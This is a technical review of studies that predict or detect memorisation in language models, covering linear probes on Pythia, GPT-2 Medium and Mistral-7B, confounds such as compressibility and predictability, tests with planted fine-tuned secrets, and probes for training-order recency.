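The public demonstration *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning* uses a classifier to predict whether Pythia-1.4B will memorise a passage when fine-tuned on it, from features of the passage taken from the model before fine-tuning. The classifier was trained on data from one fine-tuning run, and visitors can compare its predictions with what the model generated after a new run. The passages come from public collections of web pages, books, code and mathematical text.

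The demonstration reports no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how large the effect is. The model may also have seen some of the text before fine-tuning, because Pythia was trained on the Pile, which includes the PG-19 book collection and plenty of code and web text. Some of the features may therefore reflect what the model had already memorised. A cleaner version would use only passages written after 2020.

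*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) finds a strong predictor of memorisation that doesn't depend on the model at all. The paper studies distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The aim was to identify, before training, the examples that a student would memorise, so that a developer could remove them. In a logistic regression, zlib entropy had by far the largest weight (−4.50). It measures how far a standard compression program can shrink a text, and the more compressible the text is, the more likely the student is to memorise it.

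Compressibility depends only on the text, so even an untrained network's activations may partly reflect it. Compressible text tends to repeat tokens, and the average that a random attention layer computes depends on how often each token occurs. A difference in compressibility could explain part of the gap in the untrained Pythia-70M, but no one has checked whether Rupa and Andy's originals and rewrites differ in this way. Comparing their compressed sizes would take a few minutes.

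Other predictors work early in training, which is weaker evidence because the model may already have seen the text. Eichin and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to 128 passages, using each passage's loss and estimates of how different parts of the model contributed to learning it. At step 10,000, about 7 per cent of the way through training, the classifier predicted with 88.3 per cent accuracy which passages Pythia-6.9B would end up memorising. A classifier that used only the loss reached 77.3 per cent, a difference of about 14 passages, and did not catch up until the final checkpoint. For a large model, then, the internal measurements contain early information about memorisation that the loss does not. We can't tell how much of that information comes from the passage itself and how much from copies the model had already trained on.

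*Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) comes closer to separating the two. It makes its predictions after 0.2 to 0.4 of an epoch (one pass through the training data). If each example appears once per epoch, the model has not seen 60 to 80 per cent of the examples by then. The accuracy on those examples alone would indicate how well one can predict memorisation before the model sees an example.

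The paired-model design can control for memorisability, but only if the researcher labels the texts carefully. Suppose model A trains on 30 texts and memorises 20 of them. Those 20 are probably easier to memorise, so comparing them with the 30 texts that model A did not train on would again mix up memorisation with memorisability. One solution is to compare all 30 with all 30, which weakens the signal but keeps the groups comparable. Another is to compare the probe's output for the 20 memorised texts in model A with its output for the same texts in model B, where they are just as memorisable but were not in the training data.

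## Which kinds of memorised text share the signature

A probe trained on three other licences that recognises the GPL header has passed an easy test, because open-source licences resemble one another. The full MIT, Apache and BSD licences all provide the software "as is" and disclaim warranties, so a pattern they share in a model's activations may have more to do with licences than with memorisation. Memorised code or dummy Latin would be a harder test. A secret that the model learned by fine-tuning, after its original training, differs from the licences in how the model memorised it as well as in content. Rupa and Andy tried all of these.

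An earlier version of their paper shows how much a pool of similar texts can raise the score. One of its sets contains seven licence texts, including two from the GPL and two from the BSD licence, so a probe tested on one GPL text had already trained on the other. The average memorisation gap for this set was +0.583 on Pythia-70M and +0.699 on Mistral-7B, compared with +0.323 and +0.297 for the more varied sets. Low paraphrase baselines account for part of the increase, since a gap of +0.699 requires a baseline of 0.301 or less.

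### Results by content type

The seven texts for GPT-2 Medium are four legal texts and one each of code, web boilerplate and pseudo-Latin. At depth 21, where the memorisation gap peaks, held-out accuracy averages 0.917 for the legal texts and is 1.000 for each of the other three. In versions 1 and 2 of the paper, Rupa and Andy reported an accuracy of 0.50 for code and pseudo-Latin, no better than chance, and described the signature as specific to certain kinds of text.

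The difference comes from the choice of depth. The old headline figures match the results at depth 12 and the new ones match those at depth 21. A table in the earlier versions already contained both:

| Text | Type | Accuracy at depth 12 | Accuracy at depth 21 | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lorem ipsum* | pseudo-Latin | 0.500 | 1.000 | −0.18 |
| Stock line of Python | code | 0.500 | 1.000 | −1.33 |
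| Creative Commons notice | web | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.52 |
| BSD licence | legal | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.18 |
| GPL header | legal | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.31 |
| Apache licence | legal | 0.958 | 1.000 | −0.10 |
| MIT licence | legal | 0.958 | 0.667 | −0.12 |
| Paraphrase baseline | | 0.524 | 0.503 | |

In the earlier versions, Rupa and Andy preferred depth 12, where accuracy first rises sharply. They attributed the perfect scores at depth 21 to features of individual texts that emerge late in the network. But the probe tested on *lorem ipsum* had not trained on it, so a feature peculiar to that text could not have helped. The probe must have used something that also separates the other memorised texts from their comparison texts, though that need not be memorisation.

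The scores of 0.500 at depth 12 probably arose because the probe put the memorised text and its comparison text on the same side of the threshold, not because it was guessing. The 24 lead-ins barely change a text's activation, so a probe tends to give the same answer for a text whichever lead-in is used. If it gives that same answer for both texts, its accuracy is exactly one half. The memorised text may still lie further towards the memorised side, which accuracy at a fixed threshold can't show. Checking which text in each pair gets the higher output would test this.

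The perfect scores at depth 21 are weaker evidence of generality than they appear. Each non-legal type has only one text, and the "web boilerplate" is a Creative Commons notice, which is also about licensing. The only other non-legal texts are one line of Python and one passage of pseudo-Latin. A probe that classified each text at random would get both members of a given pair right one time in four, and both pairs right one time in 16. Picking the depth with the largest average gap makes two perfect scores more likely by chance.

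The probe classifies the Python line and *lorem ipsum* perfectly at its best depth, but both texts reduce the average gap over all 24 layers, which is +0.191 for the full set. When Rupa and Andy dropped each text in turn, the average rose to +0.228 without the Python line and to +0.250 without *lorem ipsum*. It also rose without the Apache licence, to +0.227, but fell to +0.095 without the BSD licence and to +0.147 without the GPL header.

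The results for Mistral-7B are similar. Between depths 3 and 10, held-out accuracy averages 1.000 for the Apache licence, 0.992 for the GPL, 0.938 for the MIT licence and 0.740 for the BSD licence. *Lorem ipsum* averages 0.557, against a baseline of 0.492. Its accuracy must be higher at other depths, because the average over all five texts and all 32 layers is 0.907. Even if accuracy on the four licences were perfect at every other depth, *lorem ipsum* would have to average about 0.64 there.

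For code, the best evidence comes from the 30 Pile documents, 28 of which are from GitHub. A probe tested on one GitHub file was trained on the other 27, so its success suggests that well-reproduced code files share a pattern. This doesn't show whether licences share it too. A direct test would be to fit a probe on the licences and test it on the GitHub files, then do the reverse.

### Legal text that the model has not memorised

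If the probe had learned only legal style, it should classify any legal passage as memorised. Rupa and Andy tested this on GPT-2 Medium with 19 passages that imitate well-known licences but contain invented names, dates and addresses. Every passage scored below −2.0 nats per token. They fitted a probe on seven memorised texts and their comparison texts, with six lead-ins each, and applied it unchanged to the new passages.

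| Depth | Held-out accuracy | Unmemorised legal text classified as memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.774 | 93.9% |
| 1 | 0.988 | 82.5% |
| 11 | 0.929 | 15.8% |
| 15 | 0.929 | 14.0% |
| 21 | 0.929 | 14.9% |
| 24 | 0.929 | 7.0% |

The 14.9 per cent error rate is 17 errors in 114 activations, from nineteen passages with six lead-ins each. Since the lead-ins matter little, the errors may come from only about three passages. The experiment used one model and one random seed, so small differences between the deeper layers mean little, but the drop between depths 1 and 11 is large.

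Held-out accuracy is highest at depth 1, but the probe there also flags more than four in five of the unmemorised legal passages, so choosing a layer by held-out accuracy alone would have meant choosing the wrong one. At that depth, the probe seems to rely on some property that licences share with imitation licences, and leaving out one licence at a time cannot reveal the error. This is the clearest sign in Rupa and Andy's results that a probe can generalise to unseen memorised texts while detecting something other than memorisation.

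Rupa and Andy interpret the table as a transition from legal style in the shallow layers to memorisation in the deeper ones. However, the 93.9 per cent at depth 0 is poor evidence about style. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector, so the last-token vector at depth 0 contains only the final token's identity and position, and can't represent legal style. If the imitations resemble the licences in length and end in the same punctuation mark, a probe would classify them alike regardless of their other words. Depth 1 is a fairer starting point because attention has by then brought in information from earlier words.

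The results from deeper layers are evidence that the probe doesn't simply detect style. But they don't show whether it detects memorisation or predictability, because the memorised texts in this experiment had log-probabilities between −0.54 and −0.002 nats per token, while the imitations were all below −2.0. A probe that detects well-predicted text would reject the imitations too.

### The flagged code

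Rupa and Andy also tested the probe on a small set of code that was meant to be unmemorised, and it flagged some of the code as memorised. They call this correct detection because several of the snippets, at −1.12 to −1.41 nats per token, meet their cut-off for memorised text.

The conclusion is consistent with that rule. The stock line of Python that Rupa and Andy count as memorised scores −1.33, in the middle of the flagged snippets' range, so its likelihood is no reason to treat it differently. But relabelling a control text after the probe has flagged it makes the control much less useful, because a false alarm can then be counted as a success. The argument also applies only to snippets above the cut-off. Any snippets the probe flagged below it would still be errors under Rupa and Andy's definition.

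The probe may instead detect predictability. This would explain why it mostly rejects the legal imitations, which GPT-2 Medium predicts badly, and flags code that the model predicts fairly well. Many tokens in code, such as closing brackets and indentation, follow from its syntax, so a model can predict them in a file it has never seen. Searching GPT-2's training data for the flagged snippets would help decide between the explanations.

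The probe may also be unreliable on code. All the memorised texts used to train it scored −0.54 or higher, so the Python line at −1.33 was apparently not among them. A linear probe assigns every input to one of its two classes, however little the input resembles the training texts. If those texts were all prose, code could be classified as memorised for reasons unrelated to memorisation or predictability. Adding pairs of memorised and unmemorised code to the training set would reduce this problem.

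### Secrets learned by fine-tuning

Researchers often study memorisation by planting a secret in a model, because they then know exactly what the model learned and when. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on the sentence "The launch code for Project Orion is 88492" until the sentence's log-probability per token exceeded −0.3. The model then gave the secret number a probability of about 0.99. They fitted a probe on naturally memorised texts in the same fine-tuned model and tested it on the secret and a decoy, which was the same sentence with a different number. The probe's accuracy was about 0.500.

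Rupa and Andy's result supports the claim that this probe doesn't separate the secret from its decoy, but not their broader conclusion that text memorised in pre-training and text memorised in rapid fine-tuning leave distinct traces. The probe would also have an accuracy of one half if it called both sentences memorised. That would be understandable, because the decoy shares the whole memorised opening, "The launch code for Project Orion is", and differs from the secret only at the end.

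A fixed threshold could hide a real signal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the probe's total is +1 for a memorised sentence and −1 for its decoy, with the threshold at zero. Fine-tuning on Project Orion then shifts the activations of any sentence that begins the same way, lowering both totals by 3. The memorised sentence now scores −2 and the decoy −4. The probe classifies both as unmemorised, so its accuracy is 0.500, although the gap between them is unchanged. Comparing the two totals directly would detect the difference.

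The position of the measurement also matters when secrets are short. In one case in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, exact recall of planted codes fell from 100 to 88 per cent while the average log-probability over the first 20 tokens hardly changed, because the errors were in a token just outside that window. Rupa and Andy's last-token reading at least comes at or after the number that distinguishes the secret from the decoy. It may come too late to detect a response to "Project Orion", but those words also appear in the decoy.

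The model learned the secret differently from the natural texts, but the secret is also much shorter, on another subject and more recently learned. Rupa and Andy suggest that a single secret may be too unlike the four licences for a probe to transfer. They therefore planted five secrets together and tested each with a probe fitted on the other four. Accuracy on the held-out secrets was 0.514, against a baseline of 0.683 for unmemorised sentences and their decoys.

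These secrets have nearly the same form, so differences in content can't explain the failure. If fine-tuning had created a strong signature common to all memorised sentences, the probe should have found it. But the test is coarse because it uses only five secrets. Each contributes 0.2 to the accuracy, which is more than the 0.169 gap between the baseline and the lower result. The high baseline also suggests that something about the endings lets a probe separate even unmemorised sentences from their decoys. The experiment is evidence against a strong common signature, but it could easily miss a weaker one.

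To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, one could fine-tune Pythia-70M to memorise one of the rewritten licences. A probe fitted on naturally memorised licences could then be tested on a text of similar style and length. The researcher should compare the probe's output on the rewritten licence before and after fine-tuning, and check that the probe still works on the natural licences. Rupa and Andy allowed the natural texts' log-probability scores to change by up to one nat per token during fine-tuning. A fall of that size would cut the typical token probability by nearly two thirds, enough to weaken the memorisation the probe was meant to learn from.

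For now, planted secrets are a doubtful way to validate a probe meant to detect natural memorisation. A good probe might miss them, and a probe that detects them might be responding to the effects of recent fine-tuning.

### A direction for training order

Krasheninnikov and colleagues show in *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency* (2025) that fine-tuning can leave a linear pattern that extends to unseen items. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on a dataset about one group of entities, then on an otherwise similar dataset about a different group. They replaced the entities' names with aliases, presumably so that the model could not draw on what it already knew about them.

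Linear probes fitted to the frozen model distinguished entities the model had learned about early from those it had learned about late with about 90 per cent accuracy, including on entities not used to train the probes. Because the two datasets were alike, the wording of an entity's description should give little indication of when the model learned about it. This is a considerable advantage over comparing well-known licences with rewritten ones, which differ in wording by construction.

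Further experiments with three or six datasets in sequence also found a direction that tracks the order of learning. With only two datasets, a probe might have detected some special effect of the last one, but a direction that orders several stages is harder to explain that way. The signal also did not seem to come from simple differences in the size of the activations or in statistics of the model's output scores. Checking the output scores matters because a model might predict recently learned material more confidently. A comparable check on Rupa and Andy's probe would show how much of its output log-probability can predict.

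Krasheninnikov and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to report which stage an entity came from, and it was right for 80 per cent of unseen entities. The model itself, as well as an outside classifier, can therefore use this information, at least after it has been trained to do so.

Recency differs from memorisation. Every entity in the experiment appeared in training, and the probe has to determine when the model encountered it. A memorisation probe has to separate texts that the model can reproduce from texts that it can't, regardless of when it learned them. An old licence and a new secret may be equally well memorised but lie far apart along a recency direction.

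This may explain Rupa and Andy's result with the Orion secret. If a probe fitted on texts memorised in pre-training gives some weight to the recency direction, fine-tuning would shift the secret and its decoy together, as in the invented example. Nobody has shown that this happens in Pythia-70M. Still, the recency result shows that we should not conclude from the failure with five secrets that fine-tuned information generally lacks a shared linear pattern. The recency study used a model over ten times as large as Pythia-70M and trained its probes on a different contrast.

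### Transfer between datasets and models

Rupa and Andy found a memorisation gap in three pretrained models, but they fitted new probes for each. A probe direction from Pythia-70M has 512 numbers, while the activations at each position have 1,024 in GPT-2 Medium and 4,096 in Mistral-7B, so the direction can't be applied to those models directly. Even two models of the same width would generally represent the same information along different directions. Their result therefore replicates the procedure across models but does not establish that the models share a signature.

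The replications also use many of the same texts, and all three models' memorised sets include the MIT, Apache, GPL and BSD licences and *lorem ipsum*. If the originals differ from the rewrites in some way unrelated to memorisation, that difference may be present in every model's test, so the three positive results are weaker evidence than they would be if each came from a separate collection of texts. Repeating the experiment on a larger model also does not widen the range of texts.

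Patel and Wang's comparison with text classifiers covered a wide range of generalisation settings, and it is still the more encouraging evidence that a probe can work on unfamiliar kinds of text. The closest evidence on transfer between fine-tuning and pre-training comes from Liu and colleagues, who fitted a membership probe on a fine-tuned copy of a model and applied it to the original. Rupa and Andy's test with the Orion secret went in the opposite direction. The modest scores of Liu and colleagues' probe concern membership, a weaker property than memorisation, so they are only slight evidence of a common trace.

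A researcher could test whether two models share a signature by running both on the same ordinary text and fitting a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. The map would translate a probe direction from the first model into the second, and the translated probe would best be tested on texts that only the second model has memorised. A probe that had learned only how the first model represents familiar wording would not be expected to work on those texts. The Pythia models suit this test because they were trained on the same data in the same order, and the larger ones memorise many sequences that the smaller ones do not.
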